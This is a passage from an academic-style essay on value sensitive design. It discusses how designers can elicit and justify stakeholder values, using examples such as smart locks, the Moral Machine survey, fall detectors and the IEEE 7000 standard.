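People often say that they care about privacy and then give their data away, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In the 2000 Harris poll, most internet users wanted websites to ask for their consent, yet most of the parents who later set up Hello Barbie clicked straight through its consent screens. The parents were not the people polled, but in De Ninno and colleagues' role-playing game, a single player knew the risks of giving away an email address, did it anyway and then regretted it.

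Some people conclude that behaviour shows what we really value and that what we say is weak evidence. People do answer interview questions for reasons other than reporting their values. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* rejects the idea that researchers can identify values simply by asking, and analyses what designers are doing when they answer, which might include presenting themselves as responsible professionals.

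But behaviour can mislead too. At the time of the Harris poll, people using Internet Explorer had to decline third-party cookies one at a time, so accepting them showed mainly that refusing was tiresome. Boenink and Kudina give the example of someone who drives to work every day. This suggests that they value comfort more than sustainability, but the habit may have begun because there was no public transport. The player's regret is another reason not to treat behaviour as proof of what people value, since people who act against a value sometimes regret it and still hold the value.

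In many cases, people's answers and behaviour may not contradict each other. People answering a poll consider consent in general, whereas a parent at a consent screen is deciding about one toy while a child waits to play. A person who values privacy can reasonably trade a little of it for something else. People's answers can also differ from other things they say. At a leadership conference, Chopra found mismatches between the values participants ranked highly in a survey and those they expressed in conversation, although people discussing business strategy might have little reason to mention some of their values.

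Designers can test these explanations against each other. If a toy's most private setting takes one tap to turn on and parents still leave it off, they may not care much. If many more turn it on once it is easy to find, the old menu was the obstacle. If they turn it on only after seeing a list of what the toy recorded, they lacked information before.

Far fewer Dutch people used the real contact-tracing app than had said in April 2020 that they would use one. The respondents may still have been sincere, because the pandemic had changed by then and the real app was not one of the hypothetical apps they had seen.

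### After people have used the technology

The study of the university plaza suggests that experiencing a technology may change people's answers about it. Many of the men who only imagined the screen objected to showing the video in a nearby apartment, while none of the men who were looking at the screen did. This is only suggestive, because the researchers compared small groups of different men and did not follow anyone over time.

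Even if the screen did change the men's views, their values may have stayed the same. They could have learned that the video was duller than they had feared, which would change their beliefs about the facts. They could have started to enjoy the view and so gained an interest in defending it. Or they could have come to understand privacy differently, and only then would the value itself have changed. An interviewer can often tell which of these happened by asking what the person now thinks was wrong with their earlier answer.

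In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and a colleague studied online discussions of Google Glass, the glasses with a built-in camera, and found people expressing new meanings of privacy. Online commenters don't represent the public as a whole, and some may never have met anyone wearing the device. But the study suggests that a team's definition of privacy, if settled before launch, may be out of date soon afterwards.

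JafariNaimi and colleagues' approach builds this possibility into the design work. Suppose the delivery company tries the pause button with 50 couriers for a month, on the hypothesis that it will serve their autonomy. If dispatchers start phoning everyone who pauses, the company learns that autonomy depends on the dispatchers as much as on the button. If couriers use the button to meet at a warm café, the company may discover that they value companionship on a lonely job, although nobody had mentioned it in an interview.

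But someone has to decide whether the month-long trial went well, and the standard they use is itself a value. A defender of the approach could reply that scientists also rely on instruments they aren't currently testing. The team can treat safety as settled while it tests autonomy, and do the reverse later. This works as long as the people involved agree on the values being held fixed. It doesn't work if the company judges the trial by delivery times and the couriers judge it by how they feel at the end of a shift.

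Boenink and Kudina concede that studying values in practice is slow, covers few cases and gives researchers a larger role in interpreting what people care about. They propose it as an addition to lists and consultations. They think it suits practices that are already broadly acceptable, where a new product may change something subtle. Where a practice is plainly wrong, established principles show more quickly what has to stop.

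### A technology nobody has met

All three views have difficulty when a person has never come across anything like the technology, because her answer may depend on how it is described. This is a problem for the discovery view, which holds that she already has the relevant values and needs only a good description of the facts. If a team calls a robot in a nursing home a "companion", she may draw on what she values in friends, and if they call it a "monitoring system", on what she dislikes about being watched. Since both terms may be accurate, a team describing a new product should test several descriptions and treat an answer that changes with the wording as unsettled.

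Researchers cannot observe everyday use of a technology that has not been introduced yet, so Boenink and Kudina suggest three substitutes. Researchers can study the existing practice as a baseline, for example how staff and residents now handle a knock on the door. They can observe settings where people already use the technology experimentally, as patients do in clinical trials. They can also examine the hopes and fears that people express about it in public, and trace these to earlier experiences.

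Trials are the most informative of the three, but a small trial misses effects that depend on scale. Having one person wear camera glasses to a party, for example, does not show what the party would be like if everyone wore them. Trials can also create the attachment that researchers then measure, as when residents grow fond of a robot they have to give back. It makes sense to ask people before, during and after a trial, and to keep all three sets of answers. The first set includes worries that people may forget once they are used to the product, and the last draws on experience they did not have at the start.

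### People who have learned to want little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed out that people who have had few options for a long time may stop wanting what they cannot get. Philosophers call wants shaped in this way adaptive preferences, and asking people the same questions again would not reveal them. Sen discussed a survey near Calcutta in 1944, after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers did. Nussbaum described women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water who did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme gave them information.

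A nursing home resident might say that she doesn't mind a camera in her room after six years of staff walking in without knocking. She no longer expects to be alone. She is sincere and would give the same answer next week, so her answer passes the test used in the kidney studies. Her behaviour also matches her answer, because she never closes the door. Observing her could even strengthen the wrong conclusion that privacy doesn't matter to her, since observers would see a daily routine with no privacy in it.

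Prototypes and help with reflection work better here because they can show a person an option she had stopped considering. The home could ask staff to knock for a month, let residents lock their doors safely, and then ask about the camera again. If she now objects, her earlier answer probably reflected what she thought she could have. A team can also ask what she would want for her daughter, or compare her answers with those of people who moved in last week and still remember having their own front door.

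Users of technology may adapt in the same way. An essay for the Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, predicted that Spectacles, a later pair of camera glasses, would cause much less concern than Google Glass. The essay leaves open whether people would have good reasons to be less concerned or would merely have grown comfortable with being monitored. Spectacles restricted what people could do with the videos, which could be a good reason. But a company should not cite lower concern alone as proof that it has solved the problem, since either explanation could account for it.

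A designer who disagrees with poor or elderly people can also misuse the label by calling their preferences adaptive and ignoring them. The resident may want the camera because she once lay on the floor for five hours after a fall, which is a good reason to want one. Before a team discounts an answer, it should be able to name the option that was missing and offer it. If she has lived with a lock and polite staff and still wants the camera, the team no longer has grounds to call her preference adaptive, though whether that preference should decide the design is a separate question.

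### Whether reasoning and documents escape the problem

Analysts who reason at a desk rely on their own intuitions instead of survey answers, but those intuitions may also depend on the question. In the Vienna experiment, students named nearly all the virtues only when asked about virtues. They may have cared about patience and courage all along and needed the right question to say so, or they may have come up with virtues only because they were asked for them. Neither an experiment like this nor a survey can distinguish the two explanations. Boenink and Kudina add that the analyst has no fixed standpoint, because the practice and the person studying it both change. An analyst can at least repeat the exercise two weeks later, starting from a product's benefits if the first attempt started from its harms, and see which values appear both times.

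A document's text stays the same however often someone reads it, but its authors' values may have changed since they wrote it. Many documents were also written in reply to a question, such as one in a public consultation, so the question's wording influenced their content. The parties to a treaty may have agreed on the word "privacy" while each understood it differently.

Boenink and Kudina propose asking what situation a rule was made for. Their example is the Dutch regulation of euthanasia, where one can ask which patients the rules fit best, what relationships those patients have with their family and doctor, and which cases make people uneasy. The same question helps with more ordinary products. A rule on children's privacy from the days of the family computer may have been written for a child who types while a parent can look over her shoulder. A child talking to a toy under the bedclothes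 isn't typing, and her parent can't see what she is doing, so the toy's makers would need to work out again what the rule was meant to protect.

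## From what people value to what a design should serve

Suppose a company makes smart locks for rented flats. Each lock opens with a phone and records every opening. The company surveys landlords, and 90 per cent say that knowing when their tenants come home is important to them. They say the same a month later, and again after trying the lock. The company now has solid evidence of what these landlords value, but it doesn't yet know whether the lock should show them the records.

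The doubt rests on a general argument:

1. Stakeholder engagement establishes what people value.
2. What a design should serve depends on what is worth serving.
3. Without a moral premise, the fact that people value something does not show that it is worth serving.
4. Therefore, engagement alone cannot settle what a design should serve.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. It doesn't imply that engagement is useless or that designers know better than the people they ask.

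### Three versions of the objection

In *What Values in Design?* (2011), the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that value sensitive design has no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Without one, a design team can't explain why a landlord's curiosity should count for less than a tenant's privacy.

Friedman and colleagues had claimed that people everywhere hold certain values and that this can give designers direction. In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) reply that even the best evidence of shared values cannot show that people should hold them. If researchers found that every society values obedience to parents, the designer of a family app would still have to decide how much obedience the app should enforce. They want designers to listen to stakeholders to learn which values are at stake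 and to get hints about trade-offs, but they think the moral direction has to come from ethical theory.

Reijers and Gordijn (2019), in *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design*, propose replacing value with virtue as the central notion. According to *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, they argue that only proper ethical reflection can ensure that a team finds morally relevant values and not just arbitrary preferences. If the lock company followed their approach, it would presumably ask what sort of landlord its product encourages people to become. Umbrello, in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, replies that the virtue approach is compatible with value sensitive design and could strengthen it. That seems right, because a team can consider both a landlord's character and a tenant's privacy.

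Critics often call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, write that the fact that people hold certain values is not sufficient to justify those values. G. E. Moore coined the name in 1903 for something narrower, the attempt to define "good" as a natural property such as pleasure. The design critics' point is closer to David Hume's complaint that writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Friedman and colleagues also accept that point, writing in 2006 that "is" does not imply "ought", so the dispute is about whether their method respects the distinction in practice.

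### Reasons as well as likings

The first premise understates what engagement can deliver, because interviewers who ask "why" also learn people's reasons. Friedman borrowed a way of sorting these reasons from the psychologist Elliot Turiel. Personal judgements concern a person's own business, conventional ones concern customs that keep social life running smoothly, and moral ones rest on fairness, rights or welfare. For example, wearing a bathrobe is normally a personal choice, but at a dignitary's funeral it breaks a convention, and many people would also call it morally wrong because it is disrespectful.

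This partly answers the complaint about whims. One tenant might dislike the lock because it is ugly, and another because her violent former husband could persuade the landlord to tell him when she is at home. An interviewer can tell these reasons apart without a theory of ethics.

But a reason can be moral in kind without being a good one. A landlord might say, "It's my property, and I have a right to know who is in it." Turiel's scheme would class this reason as moral because it appeals to a right, but someone still has to judge whether owning a flat gives him that right. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* proposes that moral values are those that override others, while costs and user satisfaction count only as factors in a trade-off. This test doesn't help here either, because the landlord and the tenant each believe their own claim overrides the other's.

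Interviews can, however, give a team an argument it hadn't thought of. When the tenant explains about her former husband, the team learns more than what she values, but it has to judge for itself whether her reason is a good one. If it is, the team can act on it even if she is the only one of 500 tenants to mention it.

### A claim to be heard

Another reply supplies the missing moral premise, which is that people affected by a technology have a claim to a say in it. On this view, a design should serve what they choose, at least within limits. If the residents of a housing block choose an ugly lobby, the architect should probably build it because the lobby is theirs, and nobody has to show that their choice was the best one.

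Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, defend an approach of this kind, based on Amartya Sen's work. People would work out what matters through critical, face-to-face discussion in small workshops, rather than starting from a fixed list of values. Much of the appeal of the public votes on how AI systems should behave comes from the same democratic idea.

The critics can answer that anyone who replies this way has conceded their argument. "People affected have a claim to a say" is itself a moral premise, and no survey could establish it, because asking people whether their answers should count assumes that they do. The premise also needs limits. Suppose most residents vote for a lock that refuses entry to one unpopular family's guests. A democrat can say that no majority is entitled to decide this, but that limit doesn't come from the vote. Democracies set such limits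 through constitutional rights. The democratic premise is therefore most convincing where a choice mainly affects the people who make it and reasonable people differ, as with whether the front door should lock itself at ten or at midnight.

### Facts about what is good for people

In practice, the gap between facts and values is often narrower than the third premise suggests. Suppose tenants with the new locks stop inviting friends home and start to sleep badly. To conclude that the locks are harming them, the only moral premise designers need is that loneliness and poor sleep are bad for people, which hardly anyone would dispute. The gap causes designers real trouble only when the premise they need is controversial.

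What people value can also be evidence of what is good for them, because they usually know their own lives better than a designer does. A tenant who says she needs to come and go unobserved is probably right. Her view is weaker evidence if she has learned to expect very little, and it is evidence only about her own life. Landlords have no special knowledge of what is good for tenants, so a survey of landlords would be a poor guide to it even if they all agreed.

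### The same argument against theories and documents

Critics who want ethical theory to decide face a parallel argument:

1. Ethical theories provide general principles.
2. The theories disagree, and their principles are too general to pick out the values for one device.
3. To choose a theory and apply it, a team needs facts and judgements that the theory doesn't contain.
4. Therefore, reasoning from theory alone cannot settle what a design should serve either.

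A utilitarian would need to know how many burglaries the lock's record prevents and how much distress it causes. A Kantian would ask whether a landlord who reads the record treats the tenant merely as a means. The landlord may well do so if the tenant had no choice, but perhaps not if she agreed to the record in return for a lower rent. Bednar and Spiekermann's students used three ethical theories to find values, which is much easier than using them to decide between values.

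Jacobs and Huldtgren accept that the classical principles are often too indeterminate to apply directly. They also doubt the opposite approach, casuistry, which compares a new case with familiar ones about which people agree. Few hotel guests object to locks that can record when someone enters a room, but a landlord who sat in the hallway writing down when each tenant came home would cause outrage. To decide which case the smart lock resembles, a team needs a norm that identifies which similarities matter, perhaps that being watched is worse in a permanent home.

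Disagreement doesn't prove that every theory is wrong, but the company has to ship a lock next spring and has no agreed way of finding out which theory is right.

Documents can also express values that a design shouldn't serve. Until 1968, British law allowed landlords to turn people away because of their race, and a designer who took values from that law would have built its injustice into the product. A law gives a company a reason to comply, provided the legislature had the authority to pass it, but a legitimate law can still be a bad one. Ethical guidelines can be bad too. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* warns that companies could mistake profit, innovation or growth for ethical principles simply because these are the current corporate norm.

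### Self-driving cars and the lives of children

In the debate about how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable accidents, a survey, an official rule and a philosophical argument conflicted. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built an online game in ten languages. In each scene, the car's brakes fail, and the player chooses who dies by deciding whether it should swerve or stay on course. In one scene, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

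The game varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a character was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old. Since one side has to die, this means players spared the young in roughly three choices out of four (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49).

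The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America. Almost half a million players also answered questions about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious players all leaned the same way on each factor. But the players chose to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of any country.

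A German ethics commission had already reached a different conclusion. Its 2017 rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features, such as age, in these dilemmas. The transport ministry adopted the 14-member commission's recommendations, as Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports. The commission agreed with the players that human life comes before animal life, but it left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

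The players had to choose one side or the other, which greatly affected the results. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simplified versions of the dilemmas to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half of them could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those without this option, 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those with it chose to treat men and women equally. They also overwhelmingly chose equal treatment for children and the elderly.

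To test whether people liked the third option only because it didn't mention killing, Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent). Obeying the law was the exception, as 53.1 per cent preferred to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

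Supporters of engagement can conclude that a better survey corrected a misleading one and that most of these respondents agreed with the German commission, but this agreement doesn't show that the commission's rule is right. Bigman and Gray point out that if the game had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. Even if most people did want racist cars, manufacturers should refuse to build them, and anyone who agrees is relying on a moral premise that didn't come from a survey.

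The 39.61 million decisions do not refute the commission's rule, but reasoning has not settled the matter either. A utilitarian can argue that a child who dies loses more years of life than a pensioner, and many people accept similar reasoning when doctors allocate kidneys. A deontologist can reply that no gain to society justifies a breach of human dignity and equality. Both positions have able defenders, and neither contains an obvious mistake.

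Awad and colleagues draw the more practical conclusion that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but that those who give children no special status will have to explain why, and face a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They add that people's willingness to buy these cars and tolerate them on the roads will depend on the rules. This is a sound use of a survey, because it predicts how people will react without assuming that they are right.

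Even that prediction depends on what researchers ask. Scientific American describes earlier studies by some of the same researchers, in which nearly 2,000 people said that a car should treat its occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would prefer to buy one that put its occupants first.

### Whether to adopt an ethical theory

Critics of value sensitive design have often proposed that it commit to an ethical theory. In a 2019 book, Friedman and colleagues explain why they decline. They write that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", which philosophers are unlikely to resolve soon, and that technology will continue to be developed in the meantime. Western theories built around welfare, freedom or virtue also compete with traditions that prioritize harmony or community. Friedman and colleagues therefore leave each project free to adopt its own theory, and they mention the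 suggestion that design work might contribute to the philosophical debate.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, based a method for designing healthcare robots on care ethics. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* lists attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness as the method's four central moral elements. Designers using the method should also consider the setting, the people involved and the task, since lifting a patient raises different questions from feeding one.

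This freedom makes sense for a general method, but it leaves each team to solve the problem itself. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, observe that it leaves researchers room for subjective interpretation. Jacobs and Huldtgren also want practitioners to choose their own theory, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a team may work without one.

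Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend mid-level principles, which are more specific than "maximise welfare" but apply to more than one case. The best-known set comes from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often accept the same principles, which is useful in a team of engineers, lawyers and marketing staff. An ethical theory used in design should also explain and justify moral claims, and be simple enough for non-ethicists to apply.

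As in a values hierarchy, a team first turns the general principle into a specific rule. For the lock, "respect autonomy" might become "landlords may not see when tenants come and go unless the tenants have agreed". If that rule conflicts with another, such as "firefighters must be able to find out who is in the building", the team weighs the two. It might let the fire service see the lock's record during an alarm.

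Critics usually object that people will specify and weigh the principles differently, and that nobody has explained how to tell who has done so correctly. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. They also rely on the claim that the main ethical theories agree in practice. The theories often do agree about informed consent, but evidently not about whether a self-driving car should save the child.

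### Capabilities and political philosophies

Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, commits to Martha Nussbaum's theory that every human being is entitled to at least a threshold level of each of ten capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as living in good health, playing, or having control over one's political and material environment. Under the theory, people decide for themselves whether to use these opportunities.

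Designers following Jacobs also look for conversion factors, the circumstances that determine whether a person can turn a product into a capability. A fitness tracker may do little for a healthy woman who lives near a park if women can't safely go out alone in her neighbourhood. A town hall with two steps and a raised doorsill keeps wheelchair users out of a place where people make political decisions. Jacobs argues that such a building may be unjust as well as inconvenient, because it leaves some of the people it is meant for below the capability threshold. This judgement doesn't depend on how many wheelchair users complain, which is an advantage where people have stopped expecting to get in.

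An obvious objection to a philosopher's list is that it is paternalistic. Nussbaum replies that she kept the capabilities abstract so that citizens could specify them, and that the list is open to revision. Jacobs would have designers and stakeholders specify them together. This makes the list less paternalistic but also less able to settle disputes. A landlord and a tenant could both appeal to "control over one's material environment", since one owns the flat and the other lives in it. Jacobs demonstrates her method on an imaginary therapy chatbot, so her article cannot show how well it works when real stakeholders disagree.

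In *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) generalise the idea. In their method, a team identifies a community, chooses a political philosophy that suits it, and rewords the philosophy's values in terms the community can use. The team then brings the reworded values to interviews and workshops, derives design requirements and tests prototypes.

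Maocheia-Ricci and Law base their example on the philosopher Eva Kittay, who criticised John Rawls's list of the basic goods that a just society distributes. The list includes freedom of thought and income, but Kittay thought it neglected people who depend on care and those who look after them. She added a sixth good, which Maocheia-Ricci and Law shorten to "care for dependants and caregivers". Without it on the list, a team designing a device for older people might consider the user but forget the daughter who gets up at night when its alarm sounds. The example is only a sketch, and nobody has tried it on a product yet.

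It is sensible for a team to choose a philosophy that suits the community, but a team can also choose one that suits the conclusion it wants. A landlords' association could develop a "property-sensitive design" from a philosophy that puts ownership first, and use it to justify having every lock report to the owner. Stating the commitment openly would let tenants see where the values came from and argue against them, but it would not make the philosophy correct.

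### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

In the method Rawls called "reflective equilibrium", people compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases. When the two clash, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until the two fit together. In a version called wide reflective equilibrium, they also take account of ethical theories and relevant facts.

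The lock company might start with the principle that a lock may record people's movements only if they have agreed.

| Case | What the principle implies | What the team thinks | What the team changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant agrees because she won't get the flat otherwise | Recording is acceptable | It is unfair to her | The principle: agreement counts only if people can refuse without serious loss |
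| A burglar forces the door at night | Recording is wrong, because he hasn't agreed | It is clearly acceptable | The principle: it protects only people who are entitled to enter |
| A tenant wants to record when her cleaner arrives, and the cleaner fears losing the job by objecting | Recording is wrong | At first, it seems acceptable because this is the tenant's home | The judgement: the cleaner needs another way to confirm her hours |

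In the third case, the team gives up its first reaction because the cleaner is under the same pressure as the tenant who needed a flat. New facts could lead to further changes. For example, if the records turn out never to help the police catch burglars, the company has much less reason to keep any.

Two teams that start with different judgements can reach different results, each of them consistent. A company run by landlords might reach an equilibrium in which tenants have hardly any privacy. Including the judgements of the people affected makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The closest research example Jacobs describes is the work of Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who based in-depth interviews on Nussbaum's list and then revised the list to account for the results.

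Jacobs recommends this approach to designers, following the philosopher Rutger Claassen, who calls someone who uses it a "philosopher-investigator". Claassen adds that such investigators keep the right to construct their theories as they think best, because a group's moral beliefs can be mistaken. This means the investigator makes the final decision. The lock company could limit this power by sending the tenants its final principle, along with every objection it rejected and its reasons. The woman who fears her former husband could then check whether the company had understood what she told it.

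## Which method comes first, and how the three are combined

The lock company started with a principle, tried it on particular cases and then wrote to its tenants. It could just as well have started by interviewing tenants or reading complaints about landlords who spied on people. Most published projects in value sensitive design also started with conceptual analysis.

Winkler and Spiekermann found 219 publications from 1996 to 2016 on the approach. Of these, 106 used none of its three investigations, 63 only analysed particular values, 22 dealt with methods and 11 proposed changes to the approach. The remaining 17 used all three investigations to develop a technology, such as a travel aid for blind and deaf-blind people or a privacy tool for web browsers.

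Sixteen of the 17 projects began with conceptual work. Nine of those teams studied people next, while the other seven did the technical work and then checked the values they had chosen with people. The remaining project, on why volunteers write for Wikipedia, began by studying people. These figures don't show whether teams reasoned about values before reading documents, because some took values from studies of earlier technologies during the conceptual stage.

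Winkler and Spiekermann call it alarming that only four teams reported going back and forth between the investigations. All four had studied people before starting the technical work. None of the seven teams that studied people last reported returning to an earlier stage. With so few projects this may be chance, but a plausible reason is that a team that already has a prototype must throw work away if interviews reveal a missing value.

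Three of the 17 projects named a reproducible method for identifying the people the technology affected. One team held a brainstorming session, one combined a literature review with interviews, and one went through the roles people would have in relation to the system. The other projects may have had methods they didn't report, but their readers can't tell whether a group is missing from the analysis because the technology doesn't affect it or because nobody thought of it.

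The later steps were no better documented. Seven teams recognised that values might conflict, but only one used a structured method, value dams and flows, to deal with such conflicts. *Exploring ethical values in software systems* (2025), a systematic review, still found a need for ways to resolve these conflicts and to build values into software. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, by Long, Novak and Walsh, reports that value sensitive design remains less well known in healthcare AI than human-centred design.

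### Whether fieldwork should come first

Le Dantec and colleagues' objection to lists of values also applies to starting with conceptual analysis. According to *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, they propose reversing the order, so that values emerge from practice before anyone frames them as concepts.

Suppose an interviewer visits a nursing home with a list of values that includes privacy. She asks a resident about cameras, he says he wouldn't like one in the bathroom, and she records a concern for privacy. He answered truthfully, but because she chose the topic from her list, she may never learn that he most fears being moved to another ward if a camera records him falling.

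Defenders of the usual order can reply that researchers need concepts to know what to look for in the field. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* advises researchers to define their key concepts before collecting data, so that discussions don't become too vague. Interviewers do need a subject, a reason for choosing these people and some idea of what counts as a value. Even the photographic studies by Le Dantec and colleagues started with a decision about whom to give cameras to. But the objection is only to deciding in advance which values people will raise, and interviewers don't need to do that.

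Friedman and colleagues would presumably reply that anyone may add to their list of twelve values. That helps only if something prompts a team to look beyond the list, and an interview guide with one heading for each of the twelve values has no obvious place for another.

A team can correct a poor start by going back to revise its first list of values. Winkler and Spiekermann cite Oliver Burmeister's work on technology for people with dementia, which shows how evidence from the field can refine a value that researchers had already identified. If teams did this routinely, the order of the methods would matter much less. But 13 of the 17 projects reported no such return, so in practice the first list may often change little.

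The objection is also stronger against lists of values than against conceptual analysis in general. An analyst can ask how a fall detector could harm each person in the building without using such a list. Fieldwork has its own bias, because the people researchers happen to meet first can set the agenda as firmly as a list can. In the plaza study, reasoning led the researchers to include the people outside the office.

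A team can keep most of the benefits of both orders by doing the analysis first and hiding it from the interviewer. The analysts write down the values they expect, and someone who hasn't seen the list interviews people with open questions. Near the end, the interviewer brings out the list and asks about anything that hasn't come up. The team then knows which values people raised themselves and which they merely agreed to, and treats the second kind as weaker evidence.

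### Three ways to study a fall detector

Fall detectors call for help when someone falls, so that the person doesn't lie on the floor for hours. Researchers have studied them through conceptual analysis, document review and conversations with users, so they are a good case for comparing what each method adds.

*Ethical issues in the use of fall detectors* (2011) uses reasoning to sort the issues under autonomy, privacy, benefit and the use of resources. It traces them to both the device and how it fits into a person's daily support, including what it requires of care services and relatives. It argues that manufacturers have a duty to disclose a detector's "ethical side-effects", and that anyone deciding whether to provide one should work through a checklist of questions.

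A team that prefers to start with documents could use a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject. *Ethical issues related to the use of gerontechnology in older people care*, by Sundgren, Stolt and Suhonen, is a scoping review of technology in the care of older people. Individual studies are also worth reading. Those cited in the 2011 article include research on whether detectors reduce the fear of falling, how long people over 90 lie on the floor after a fall, and how relatives experience the electronic tracking of people with dementia. Reducing the fear of falling is a benefit in itself, since even a detector that never detects a fall might give somebody the confidence to walk to the garden. An analyst who writes down "benefit" could easily overlook this and think only of broken hips.

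Older people who helped to design a wearable sensor raised more practical matters. They wanted changes to its shape, colour and size, and suggested building it into jewellery or a watch. Reliability was essential to them, and they discussed whom the device should alert and why. Several disliked having to carry a smartphone with it. They also criticised the short range of its connection to the phone, because it might restrict their activities and make them less independent. An ethicist considering autonomy would probably think of consent and surveillance before this problem.

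The table combines these findings with some invented examples of what a team might hear if it carried on.

| Method | Contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | Issues of autonomy, privacy, benefit and the use of resources | Documented |
| Conceptual analysis | A duty to inform people about ethical side-effects | Documented |
| Document review | Fear of falling and time spent on the floor as subjects of earlier research | Documented |
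| Document review | An inspection report on a home where staff switched off the alarms at night | Illustration |
| Engagement with older people | A short range may restrict their activities | Documented |
| Engagement with users in the English West Midlands | The public and care professionals know too little about the devices' advantages and disadvantages | Documented |
| Engagement with families | A daughter who can look in at any hour feels guilty whenever she doesn't | Illustration |
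| Engagement with carers | A night nurse leaves a dying resident to answer a false alarm | Illustration |

The ethical analysis and the stakeholder engagement both pointed to a need for better information. The analysis concluded that manufacturers owe people an account of the drawbacks, and focus groups and interviews in the West Midlands found that people lacked one. The two methods were more useful together because the interviews show that the problem exists and the analysis identifies who should fix it.

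The guilty daughter is invented, but in the case from Pommeranz and colleagues, the designers who replaced camera pictures with a virtual room did overlook the burden on people like her. Talking to relatives early would probably have revealed it, but more careful reasoning might have done so too. *Ethical issues in the use of fall detectors* treats the response expected of family carers as part of the subject. The designers had asked how the system would affect the person being watched, and they could have asked the same about the person watching without interviewing anyone.

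### How far the methods overlap

Researchers can measure what each method adds only by applying two of them separately to one technology and counting the values that both found, but they rarely do this. Bednar and Spiekermann's comparison with product roadmaps did not involve documents or the people affected, and the three methods that Pommeranz and colleagues tried on the same six people were all forms of stakeholder engagement.

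*Value sensitive design for self‑sovereign identity solutions* compares reasoning with later evidence. It concerns uNLock, an app proposed in 2020 that would have let people prove a negative COVID-19 test at the door of a Dutch healthcare facility. When no similar system was in use, an ethics group listed the stakeholders, benefits and harms, and derived values from them. It later compared its results with studies of related systems for health workers, including a workshop in which stakeholders ranked eight design principles. The comparison is valuable because the group had committed to its answer before seeing this evidence. However, the same people wrote the original analysis and judged how well it matched the later studies, and the systems in those studies had a different purpose, dealing with staff qualifications.

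A team that keeps its lists separate can use the overlap to estimate how much it has missed. Ecologists do something similar when they catch fish in a lake, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = (values found by reasoning × values found in interviews) / values found by both

If a team finds 12 values by reasoning and 10 through interviews, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 / 6). The team has found 16 different values, so about four are still missing.

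The estimate assumes that a value found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is doubtful, because both methods find obvious values such as privacy and miss obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on whether the team counts "control" and "autonomy" as the same value. If a generous analyst finds 8 matches, the total falls to 15 and only one value is missing. If a strict analyst finds 4, the total rises to 30 and 12 are missing. The calculation is therefore too rough for deciding when to stop, but a small overlap between two long lists is a clear sign that the team should keep looking.

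### IEEE 7000

In 2021, IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7000, a standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it the next year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Unlike most guidance on values, the standard sets out a process that a company can follow and an auditor can check.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, describe a closely related process and try it on a telemedicine start-up. Spiekermann wrote the first drafts of the standard, so the description is well informed but hardly neutral. The table shows the main steps and how they use the three methods.

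| Step | Main method | In the telemedicine case |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system, its partners and the people it affects | Conceptual analysis | 20 stakeholders, including patients without internet access and young doctors without a reputation |
| Ask stakeholder representatives about consequences, character and duties | Stakeholder engagement, using questions from ethical theory | 253 positive and 214 negative possible effects |
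| Group the answers into core values | Conceptual analysis | 14 core values, after several days' work |
| Rank the core values and check them against laws and human rights agreements | Conceptual analysis and document review | Equality came first |
| Complete the definition of each value | Conceptual analysis and document review | Privacy gained aspects from data protection law |
| Write requirements and guard against failures | Technical work | For example, doctors on the platform don't see a patient's insurance status |

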